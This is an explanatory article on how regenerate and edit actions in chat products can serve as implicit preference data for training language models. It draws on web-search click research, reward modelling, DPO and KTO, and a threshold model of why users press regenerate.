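# Regenerate and edit actions as implicit preference data for language models

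## What are regenerate and edit signals, and how do they become training data?

A large language model writes text by sampling one word or word fragment after another from a probability distribution. People who use one through a chat window or an editor may then ask for another version of the answer, fix a sentence, copy a paragraph into an email, or close the window. The chat or editing software can log each of these actions, and developers can use the log as evidence about which answers people prefer. A regenerate signal is a logged request for a new answer to an unchanged prompt. An edit signal is the logged difference between the model's text and the user's edited version.

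Regenerate and edit signals are forms of implicit feedback, which is evidence about users' preferences drawn from what they do while working on their own tasks. Explicit feedback comes from asking users for a judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Clicks in web search were the first large source of implicit feedback, and companies now train language models on the equivalent signals from chat.

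### What the software logs

Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon's guidance for designers of chat interfaces, describes the basic form of regeneration. When the user presses a button, the software sends the model the same prompt and earlier conversation, and the model samples a new answer. The model isn't told that the user disliked the first answer. If the user types "try again" instead, the phrase enters the conversation as a new message. Regenerating an answer removes any messages that came after it. Users can also regenerate an answer they stopped partway through, in which case the rejected text is only a fragment.

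The two answers are therefore random draws from the same distribution, and resampling does not by itself make the second better than the first. Anything we can learn about quality from a regenerate comes from the user's decision to press the button and what they do next.

Many products offer more than a plain retry. GitHub (2025) lets users of Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers, send the same prompt and context to a different model. The chat service described in Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* has "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise" under a single icon. AI Design Patterns, a site about interface design, lists the same options for ChatGPT, plus "Search the web" and "Think longer". Choosing "More Concise" changes the instructions, so the second response answers a different request. Logging all of these as "retry" mixes random variation with changes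 of model and task.

Interfaces also differ in whether the old answer stays visible. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes arrows that switch between versions, though users can regenerate only the latest answer in a chat. GitHub also keeps earlier responses available. On OpenAI's forum, in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, the user ZhurinovBeket complained that the previous answer vanished after each retry. Users who can't see the old answer have to compare it with the new one from memory.

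The software logs each action as an event, typically with the time, session, model name, kind of action and the answer it concerned. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists the data that a company can collect about its own programmers' use of Microsoft's code editor. The list includes events for accepting or rejecting suggested changes, either a whole file or a single block at a time, and counters for copying, inserting, applying, following up and thumbs votes. Two survival scores between 0 and 1 measure how much of the accepted code is still there later, so they reflect edits that users make after clicking accept. The list has no counter for retries. By default the export also leaves out prompts and answers, so it can be used to calculate an acceptance rate but not to train a model, because every training record needs the text.

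Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, released a log that does hold the text. It comes from Chai Research, a company whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The dataset has 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot response. Alongside the text are the turn number, the number of messages the user sent afterwards, a flag for regeneration and a star rating if the user gave one. Leaving produces no event of its own here: it shows up as a zero in the count of later messages. From the same log the researchers compute a retry rate, the share of responses that users regenerated at least once:

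$$\text{RetryRate} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} G(r)$$

where $R$ is the set of all responses and $G(r)$ is 1 if a user regenerated response $r$ and 0 otherwise.

### Cost, coverage and meaning

The case for using such logs is mostly economic. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that explicit feedback is costly and hard to scale because users must interrupt what they are doing, whereas software collects copies and clicks passively. The Chai platform asks for a star rating on 5% of responses but has a regeneration flag for every one. The ratings it receives are also skewed, with 84.3% giving the maximum of four stars and 1.6% giving one.

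The two kinds of feedback also come from different people. Much explicit feedback comes from hired contractors, who may rank tens of thousands of responses for one system, as Irvine and colleagues note. Contractors judge answers to other people's questions, whereas a user who edits an email knows who will read it and what it has to achieve. But contractors rate every item in the queue, while users act only when they have a reason to, so the log overrepresents the people who tend to act and the tasks that prompt action. Some researchers use even less deliberate signals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and gaze to predict which answer a person prefers, and removing the mouse data hurt its predictions more than removing the gaze data.

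What implicit feedback lacks is a fixed meaning. A thumbs-down is a verdict because the interface presents it as one. A regenerate becomes a verdict only with an assumption about why people press the button. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to personalise a model from a user's past sessions, puts the assumption into a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x) \mid \text{the intervention carries feedback}\big] > 0$$

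Here $R_u(Y,x)$ is the satisfaction of user $u$ with answer $Y$ to request $x$, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the model's answers just before and after the user stepped in. The claim is only about the average, so it allows for cases in which the model misread the feedback or the user's goal changed.

### From preferences to a trained model

Developers usually train on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as preferred. The standard statistical model of such a choice goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

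$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The model attributes inconsistent choices to chance and has no term for a systematic bias, such as favouring whichever answer came last. Because it uses only the difference between scores, a pair can show which answer is better but not whether either is good.

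A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, built one by removing the final layer of a language model and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

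The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, which leads to a larger correction.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$, the language model that writes the answers, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

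The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

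Their own contribution, DPO for short, makes the separate reward model unnecessary. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, but in the Bradley-Terry formula it cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs, with the policy's own change in log-probability standing in for the score:

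$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the other by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5, and the policy implies a 62% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. This matters for logged data because a pair with reversed labels looks just like a pair that the policy has ranked wrongly. The cancellation also requires both answers to share the same prompt, which a draft and its "More Concise" replacement do not.

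Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did away with the pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs one answer and one label, good or bad. The name refers to prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky described people as judging outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. In KTO the outcome is $r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence, the average of that quantity over the policy's own answers. The method assigns each example a value

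$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

and minimises $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y - v(x,y)]$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. The loss falls when a good answer rises above the reference point or a bad one sinks below it.

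The weights exist because logs rarely contain equal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. If a log has ten kept answers for every regenerated one and $\lambda_D$ is 1, then $\lambda_U$ should be between about 6.7 and 10.

The KTO paper reports that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after 90% of the good examples were discarded. The labels came from splitting up existing preference datasets, so these results are evidence about the loss function, not about labels taken from a usage log. The paper recommends KTO when feedback comes as good-or-bad labels or when preference pairs are noisy and contradictory, and predicts that DPO will do better on clean pairs.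 Part of the reason is that KTO nearly ignores examples whose $r_\theta$ is far from the reference point, whether they are mislabeled or just hard to learn.

### One email as a log and as training data

Suppose a tenant asks for a short email telling the landlord, Ms Okafor, that the heating has failed. Draft A opens with "I am writing to formally notify you" and runs to three paragraphs. The tenant regenerates. Draft B has four sentences, among them "The heating has stopped working" and "Please send someone when you can." The tenant changes these to "The heating in flat 4 stopped working on Monday" and "Could someone come before Friday?", copies the result (B′) and closes the window. The raw log might look like this:

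| Time | Event | Answer | Stored with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | prompt sent | none | text of the prompt, $x$ |
| 09:14:06 | answer complete | A | full text, model version |
| 09:14:31 | regenerate | A | no new instructions |
| 09:14:35 | answer complete | B | full text, same model version |
| 09:15:20 | edit | B | two sentences replaced, giving B′ |
| 09:15:48 | copy | B′ | full text |
| 09:15:52 | window closed | B′ | no rating |

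The log is this complete only because the tenant edited inside the product. If they had pasted B into a mail program and changed it there, the log would show that they copied B but not that they edited it.

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for a training library, defines formats that fit this material. A preference record has a prompt, a "chosen" text and a "rejected" text. An unpaired preference record has a prompt, one text and a label of true or false. A prompt-completion record has only a prompt and a text to imitate. The tenant's two minutes could yield all of the following:

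| Record | Contents | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry pair | $x$, chosen B, rejected A | A fell short, and B is better than A |
| Edit pair | $x$, chosen B′, rejected B | the changes made B a better answer to $x$ |
| Label from the regenerate | $x$, A, false | people regenerate answers they find bad |
| Label from the absence of a regenerate | $x$, B, true | people are satisfied with answers they do not regenerate |
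| Label from the copy | $x$, B′, true | people copy text because it serves them |
| Text to imitate | $x$, B′ | B′ is good enough to be a model answer |

The word "chosen" fits the retry pair badly. An annotator who compares two answers sees both, but B did not exist when the tenant pressed the button. Labeling A "false" requires fewer assumptions because it doesn't involve judging B. Irvine and colleagues used this approach, labeling each response 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise.

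An edit can also be read in a weaker or a stronger way, as showing that the user's version is better than the draft or that it is a gold standard. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024), which gives email editors as an example, assumes only that the user's version is better by the user's own standard: $R^*(x, \text{B′}) > R^*(x, \text{B})$. People fix some errors but seldom rewrite a text until it is ideal, so the paper's method learns from the pair, whereas the record in the last row of the table treats the edited text as a gold standard.

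Some of these records contradict each other. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* accepts preference pairs and splits each into a true label for the chosen text and a false label for the rejected one. For the edit pair, this marks B false, but Irvine and colleagues' rule marks B true because the tenant did not regenerate it. A single true-or-false label cannot show that the tenant kept B but still had to fix it. Preference pairs avoid the conflict because they can rank B above A and below B′.

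## What did web search research find out about clicks?

Search engines can log which links users click. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims argued that several early systems were wrong to treat every click as an endorsement of the page behind the link. His evidence came from a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University that had run three ranking methods. People who compared the rankings found them substantially different in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently clicked the most promising of the links they looked at, however good or bad those links were.

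If that is right, interpreting a click requires knowing what else the user saw. Click logs don't record this, so researchers used eye tracking.

### The eye-tracking study

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, gave 34 Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google. Five asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five asked for a fact, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students chose their own search terms and could rephrase them as often as they liked. They knew the study was about web search but not that it was about the results page. The eye tracker produced complete data for 29 of them.

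In a second phase, 22 new students answered the same questions, but this time the researchers manipulated the search results. A program between the browser and Google kept the original order for one group (normal), exchanged the top two results for another (swapped) and reversed the order of all results on the page for a third (reversed). None of the students suspected the manipulation. Only 16 of them provided usable eye-tracking data, six in the normal group and five in each of the others.

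To measure quality, the researchers asked five judges who had not taken part as searchers to rank the snippets by how likely they looked to lead to the answer. The judges could declare ties, and they saw the snippets in random order so that Google's ranking could not influence them. When two judges both had a preference between two snippets, they agreed 89.5% of the time. That is a realistic ceiling for the accuracy of any rule that infers preferences from clicks, since people asked directly don't agree more often. In the second phase the judges had larger sets to rank, and they agreed 82.5% of the time on snippets and 86.4% on the pages themselves.

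Eye-tracking data showed that students mostly read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two snippets almost immediately and about equally often, and paid much less attention to results they had to scroll to. Before clicking link 3, they had looked at snippet 2 in 82.6% of cases and at snippet 1 in 73.9%. They looked at the snippet just below a clicked link only about half the time. So if a user clicks link 3 and not link 2, the user probably saw link 2 and passed over it, but may not have seen link 6.

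Quality clearly affected what students clicked. In the reversed group, the average position of a clicked link moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. If students had clicked by position alone, both figures would have been about the same in the two groups.

### Trust bias and quality bias

Students looked at the top two snippets about equally often but clicked the first link far more. To check whether Google's first result was simply better, Joachims and colleagues sorted the results pages by which of the top two snippets the judges preferred. In the table below, "link 1" and "link 2" are the positions the student saw, and the last two columns leave out pages where the student clicked both links or neither.

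| Group | Judges' view | Pages | Clicked only link 1 | Clicked only link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | link 1 better | 36 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | link 2 better | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | no difference | 29 | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | link 1 better | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | link 2 better | 36 | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | no difference | 50 | 11 | 3 |

If position made no difference, the better link would win the same share of these clicks wherever it stood. In the normal group, it won 19 of 20 when it came first and 2 of 7 when it came second. That gap could also have arisen if Google's first result was far better on the pages where it was better, and only slightly worse on the others. But the pattern was similar in the swapped group, where Google's first result was shown second. There the better link won 15 of 16 clicks when it came first and 7 of 17 when it came second. Where the judges saw no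 difference, link 1 got 20 of the 24 clicks across the two groups.

The 2005 paper calls this trust bias, meaning that people choose the first result because the system ranked it first. In the longer 2007 journal version, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues conclude only that position influences clicks (p = 0.003 in both groups) and offer trust as a conjecture about why. The eye-tracking data allow another explanation, so "position bias" is a safer name for the effect. Before clicking link 1, students had looked at snippet 2 only 56.8% of the time, so some of them may have clicked the first acceptable result without comparing it with others.

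The effect also exists outside the laboratory. For *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims ran a search engine for a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of searches. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result into first or second place, users clicked it more often than they had clicked the fifth.

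Quality bias means that a choice depends on how good the other options are. To measure it, Joachims and colleagues ranked the snippets by relevance, with 1 for the snippet the judges rated most relevant, and looked at clicks on the top five positions, where the reversed group saw the least relevant results. Students in that group clicked less relevant snippets, with an average relevance rank of 3.27, compared with 2.67 in the normal and swapped groups. The journal version compares only the normal and reversed groups, and the gap there is smaller (2.10 against 2.45) but still statistically significant.

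A user may click a page because it looked good, because it was at the top of the results, or because the other results looked worse. The log entry is the same in all three cases, so a click can't be read as an absolute judgment of the page.

The strength of these biases is less certain. The study had few participants, all students at one university, and the swapped and reversed groups were very small. In 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated a companion experiment by the Cornell group with 25 German students, reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. The result Google ranked first drew about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and about 50% when shown last on a reversed page. Position still affected clicks, but relevance affected them much more. Position had a larger effect than relevance on where people looked.

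Most of these students were studying library and information science, which may have made them unusually careful searchers. The students, rather than outside judges, also rated the relevance of the results after each search. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it could have inflated the effect of relevance if students gave higher ratings to results they had just clicked.

### From clicks to preference pairs

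If a click is a choice among the options a user saw, it can still show that one option looked better than another. Joachims had proposed a rule for extracting these preference pairs in 2002, and the 2005 study tested it along with four others. Suppose a page has seven links and a user clicks link 3, then link 1, then link 5. The table gives the pairs each rule produces, with "3 > 2" meaning link 3 is better than link 2. Accuracy is how often a pair matched a judge's preference between the two snippets, leaving out ties, so guessing would score 50%.

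| Rule | Pairs from the example | Pairs per query | Accuracy, first phase | Accuracy, reversed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 3 > 2, 5 > 2, 5 > 4 | 1.37 | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 5 > 2, 5 > 4 | 1.18 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Click > Earlier Click | 1 > 3, 5 > 3, 5 > 1 | 0.20 | 67.2% | 28.6% |
| Click > Skip Previous | 3 > 2, 5 > 4 | 0.37 | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| Click > No-Click Next | 1 > 2, 3 > 4, 5 > 6 | 0.68 | 84.1% | 70.0% |

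Under the "Click > Skip Above" rule, a clicked link counts as preferred to every unclicked link above it. These preferences agreed with human judgments 80.8% of the time, fairly close to the 89.5% agreement between judges, and reversing the order of the results did not significantly reduce the rule's accuracy. The rule accounts for trust bias because it produces a pair only when the user has skipped a link that the search engine ranked higher. It accounts for quality bias because it compares links from the same page without labeling either as good.

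"Last Click > Skip Above" keeps only the pairs that come from the user's final click. The pairs from earlier clicks were just 67.1% accurate in the first phase, so people seem to choose better once they have opened a page or two. "Click > Skip Previous" compares a clicked link only with the link directly above it, which the user is most likely to have read. It did about as well as the original rule but produced far fewer pairs.

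The data do not support "Click > Earlier Click", which assumes that a later click marks a better result than an earlier one because the user was not satisfied with the first page and came back to try another. Its accuracy was 67.2% in the first phase but 28.6% in the reversed group, which would mean that the earlier click was usually the better one there. The samples are small (the second figure has a margin of error of 27.5 points), but the difference between the normal and reversed groups is statistically significant. Joachims and colleagues suspect that students facing a reversed page read more of it before clicking anything, so their first click was already well informed.

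"Click > No-Click Next" has the highest accuracy in the first phase, but that figure is misleading. The rule counts a clicked link as better than the unclicked link just below it, so every pair agrees with the order on the page. Google's order is right more often than not, which raises the rule's accuracy. Someone who blindly clicked the first link every time would generate pairs that were 62.4% accurate. The reversed group is a fairer test because its pages show Google's results in reverse order, and there accuracy falls to 70.0%. This is still better than chance, but the pairs only confirm the ranking the search engine already has, so there is little to learn from them.

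By the same reasoning, the 80.8% for "Click > Skip Above" is more impressive. Its pairs contradict Google's order, so a student clicking at random on a normal page would probably have scored below 50%.

All these figures measure agreement about snippets, which can be misleading. When the judges assessed the actual pages, accuracy was about three points lower on average. The exception was "Click > Earlier Click", which rose from 46.9% to 64.3% across the second phase, plausibly because users who opened a disappointing page went back and chose another, using information the snippets did not contain.

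### The reversed-ranking problem

The most useful rule, "Click > Skip Above", has a serious flaw because it can only produce preferences for a lower link over a higher one. Radlinski and Joachims write that these preferences "always oppose the presented ordering".

In the seven-link example, the rule produced 3 > 2, 5 > 2 and 5 > 4. Reversing the list to 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 satisfies all three pairs, because it puts link 3 above link 2 and link 5 above links 2 and 4. Reversal satisfies every pair the rule could extract from any page, since the rule only ever prefers a lower link to a higher one. An algorithm that looks for the ranking with the fewest violated pairs can therefore get a perfect score by reversing the original order, without using any information about the pages.

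This happens because the rule generates a pair only when a user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one. When the ranking has worked, the user clicks the first link and leaves, and the rule generates nothing. The training set therefore contains the ranking's mistakes and almost none of its successes, so the data as a whole can favor the wrong ranking even if each pair is correct.

Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, met this problem when they trained a search engine for Cornell's library website. Their ranking function gave each document $d$ and query $q$ a score

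$$\mathrm{rel}(d,q) = w \cdot \Phi(d,q)$$

where $\Phi$ is a list of features and $w$ holds the weight of each. Some features link particular search words to particular documents. Another 28 record the document's place in the original ranking: whether it was in the top 1, the top 2 and so on to the top 10, then the top 15, the top 20 and so on to the top 100. The document in first place has all 28 of these features, and the one in hundredth place has only the last. Negative weights on these features would reverse the ranking and satisfy nearly all of the training pairs.

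To rule that out, Radlinski and Joachims required each of the 28 weights to be at least a positive minimum, $w_{\min}$. The original first result then starts at least $28\,w_{\min}$ ahead of a document from outside the top 100, and only the weights that connect documents with search words can make up the difference. The training method keeps those weights small unless enough pairs support a larger value. In effect, the constraint restores the missing information that the original ranking was mostly right.

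With that constraint, the clicks were useful for training a new ranking. The researchers collected 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks and extracted 120,134 preference pairs, many of them by comparing results across successive searches for the same thing. They then showed library users a blend of the old and new rankings. The new ranking attracted more clicks in 32% of about 1,200 searches and the old one in 20%, with the rest tied.

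In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) used simulated searchers to test how much error the method could tolerate. They made the searchers progressively worse at judging a page from its snippet, which raised the share of wrong pairs from 5% to 48%. The rankings improved at every error level, though by less as the errors increased. Giving the searchers extra trust in the top results had no lasting effect. Improvement with 48% of pairs wrong is surprising, and the researchers warn that some of it may be an artifact of their set-up. The simulation also kept a minimum weight on the original ranking, so it does not show that the pairs would be safe to use without that minimum.

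The KL penalty is a comparable safeguard for language models. It limits how far misleading data can shift the policy, but it doesn't distinguish good pairs from bad ones.

### From ten links to one answer

A search results page usually shows ten options at once, while a chat window usually shows one. "Click > Skip Above" worked because users had seen and passed over some results before choosing another, and a single chat answer doesn't allow that comparison. A user who keeps the first answer hasn't rejected any other, and one who presses regenerate rejects an answer without having seen a better one. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* gives the scarcity of click-like signals in chat as a main reason researchers have made so little use of implicit feedback there.

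Search pages now often begin with a generated answer. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people using pages that had an AI-written overview above the usual ten links. Participants scanned the links much as people did in the older studies, with attention and clicks falling from the top down. But they spent an average of 27.3 seconds on the overview and 14.8 seconds on all the links together. The researchers had removed the overview's source links, so a reader who found everything there had nothing to click. Chat logs have the same gap. A searcher usually has to click to reach a page, but a chat user can read an answer and be satisfied with it without creating an event in the log.

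Chat has one advantage over search, which is that users can read the whole answer before they act on it, whereas searchers choose a result from its snippet. But few products can track users' eyes to check whether they read the answer. Mouse movements may help a little. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* found that they follow the reader's gaze more closely in long responses, where people have to scroll.

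Both biases probably have counterparts in chat, but they would be harder to detect. The Cornell researchers could measure trust bias because they could swap two adjacent links. If a chat user accepts a mediocre answer because the system offered it, the log has no second answer that would reveal this. Quality bias would come from the answers the user remembers or expects. Someone used to a stronger model may regenerate an answer that someone else would keep.

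In the journal version of their study, Joachims and colleagues also paired clicked links with links that the same student had skipped in an earlier search. Those pairs were 84.5% accurate in the normal group but only 54.6% in the reversed group, which is not distinguishable from guessing. The researchers attribute this to students having to compare from memory, since the older links were no longer on the screen. Chat users also have to compare from memory whenever the interface hides the answer they have just replaced.

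The retry pair is most similar to "Click > Earlier Click", since both assume that what a user turns to later is better. That rule's poor accuracy can't be assumed to apply to chat, because those students were choosing among visible links whose order affected what they opened first. But it does mean that the assumption needs to be tested separately for chat.

The reversed-ranking problem affects edit pairs more than retry pairs. Retry pairs always favour the later answer, just as "Click > Skip Above" always favours the lower link. But a search engine can learn to use a link's original rank, whereas nothing in the text of a regenerated answer marks it as the second attempt. If the same model wrote both answers to the same prompt, always preferring the later one mostly adds noise, because the learner has no pattern to exploit. In edit pairs, the preferred text always contains a person's changes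 and the rejected text is always the model's own, so a policy can satisfy many pairs by moving away from its usual wording, including wording that was fine. Drafts that people used unchanged would counter this, but they produce no edit pairs, just as a click on the first link produces no pair in search.

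## What does pressing regenerate say about the answer it replaces?

How often the second answer in a retry pair really is the better one depends on why people press regenerate.

The tenant writing to Ms Okafor probably regenerated draft A because it was stiff and far too long. But the log entry would look the same if the model had refused to write the email or stopped halfway through. It would also look the same if the tenant thought draft A was fine but was curious about what else the model would write, wanted a few versions to choose from, or hoped for a friendlier tone. Almost anyone would call a refusal or half an email a bad answer. A stiff email is bad for this tenant but might suit someone writing to a lawyer, and a tenant who is just curious hasn't judged draft A at all.

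Chat products encourage all of these uses. Cloudscape Design System presents the button as a way to see other versions of an answer, or to get a new one after stopping an answer that was getting too technical. Menus like the ChatGPT one described in AI Design Patterns capture some reasons for regenerating, since a user who picks "More concise" presumably found the answer too long. A plain retry doesn't record why the user wanted another answer.

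### Why people retry

No published study seems to have asked people why they pressed regenerate and counted their reasons. The closest evidence comes from studies of what people type after an answer and from companies' accounts of their own users.

For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked people to submit their ChatGPT conversations and mark the answers that had disappointed them. After removing unreliable entries, they had 377 such answers from 94 people. The most common complaint was that the model had misunderstood what the user wanted (32%), followed by answers that were too general or unoriginal (21%), poor format or tone (20%), inaccuracy (16%) and refusals (5%).

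When a response disappointed users, they did something like a retry in only 9.4% of cases, by repeating their prompt or asking for "more" or "another". They spelled out what they wanted in 38.4% of cases and did nothing about the problem in 34.4%. Users rated repeating the prompt 4.0 out of 10 for effectiveness, compared with 6.0 for giving more specific instructions. People who knew little about language models were more likely to repeat the prompt or do nothing, so a log of retries may overrepresent beginners.

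The study can't be used to estimate how many retries come from curiosity, because Kim and colleagues collected only disappointing answers and removed conversations that people held for fun or to test the model. They also looked at typed prompts, not at use of the regenerate button.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) included satisfied users too. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models about tasks they chose and wrote private notes on why they sent their messages and what they thought of the answers. Users retried or revised the previous task in 2.9% of their messages and asked for a new variation of it in 2.3%. If people used the regenerate button in the same proportions, 44% of retries would come from users who wanted another version, whether or not the last one was bad. The comparison is loose because someone who types a request for a variation can also change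 the request.

A developer may not be able to work out from the conversation why a user pressed regenerate. Three leading models of early 2026 guessed why users in ThoughtTrace had sent particular messages, and their guesses scored an average of 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the explanations in the users' own notes. For users' reactions to answers, the average was 2.54. Newer models may do better, but Jin and colleagues point out that the right explanation often depends on circumstances the user never mentioned. A button press should be even harder to explain because it contains no words.

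Developers can easily mistake requests for changes for signs of failure. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a creative assistant with a gallery that users could search and a chat that could also generate new material. It reports that 44.4% of chat users reformulated their requests, compared with 33.1% of gallery users. The higher rate does not show that chat failed more often, because gallery users reformulated when results were irrelevant, while most chat users wanted to change something the assistant had made for them, with requests such as "make it bluer". The paper separates the two cases by checking whether the assistant had run a search on that turn. A log of plain retries has no comparable information for separating them.

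MiniMax, whose apps Talkie and Xingye let people role-play with fictional characters, gives the most direct account of the regenerate button. It found that retries cluster at turning points in the story, such as a confession, where users regenerate until they get their own "perfect moment". The company concludes that these users are not grading the answer as a pass or a fail. It publishes no counts, and people doing practical tasks, such as writing to a landlord, presumably behave differently. If MiniMax is right, a retry in role-play may be more a sign that the moment mattered to the user than that the answer was bad.

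Developers could ask users why they regenerated. *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, suggests offering a short list of reasons, including a wrong topic, a factual error and "just curious what else it would say". The post advises keeping the question optional, since users might otherwise abandon the session. Those who answer might not be typical, a common problem with explicit feedback, but even a small sample of reasons would be valuable because the usefulness of the whole log depends heavily on how many retries come from curiosity.

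### A threshold model of the retry

In a simple model of regeneration, the quality $q$ of an answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Users always retry when quality is below a threshold $t$, and above it they retry out of curiosity with probability $c$. The new answer's quality is drawn independently from the same distribution, so it beats an old answer of quality $q$ with probability $1-q$.

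Users retry a share $t$ of all answers because they are bad, and a share $c(1-t)$ out of curiosity. To find how often a retry happens and also produces a better answer, we add up $1-q$ over both groups:

$$\int_0^t (1-q)\,dq + c\int_t^1 (1-q)\,dq = t\left(1-\frac{t}{2}\right) + \frac{c(1-t)^2}{2}$$

Dividing by the total share of retries gives the probability that a retry pair has the right label:

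$$P(\text{new answer better} \mid \text{retry}) = \frac{t(1-t/2) + c(1-t)^2/2}{t + c(1-t)}$$

The table sets $t$ at 0.2, so that one answer in five is bad enough for everyone to retry it.

| Curiosity rate $c$ | Share of answers retried | Share of retries due to curiosity | Average quality of the replaced answer | Probability that the new answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
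| 0.05 | 24% | 17% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 44% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When nobody retries out of curiosity, 90% of the pairs are correct, entirely because the replaced answers are poor. The new answers average 0.5 in quality in every row, since the model generates them the same way whatever the user's reason for retrying. The last column is always 1 minus the column before it.

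So pressing regenerate is evidence only about the rejected answer. If a developer replaced the new answer with another from the same model that nobody ever saw, the resulting pair would be correct just as often. What the user does with the new answer is separate evidence, which this analysis leaves out.

Even a low rate of retrying out of curiosity makes the preference data much less reliable. With $c$ at 0.05, users retry only one acceptable answer in twenty, but most answers are acceptable, so these retries make up a sixth of the total. The labels they produce are less accurate than random ones, because the replaced answers have an average quality of 0.6, which means that the new answer is worse 60% of the time.

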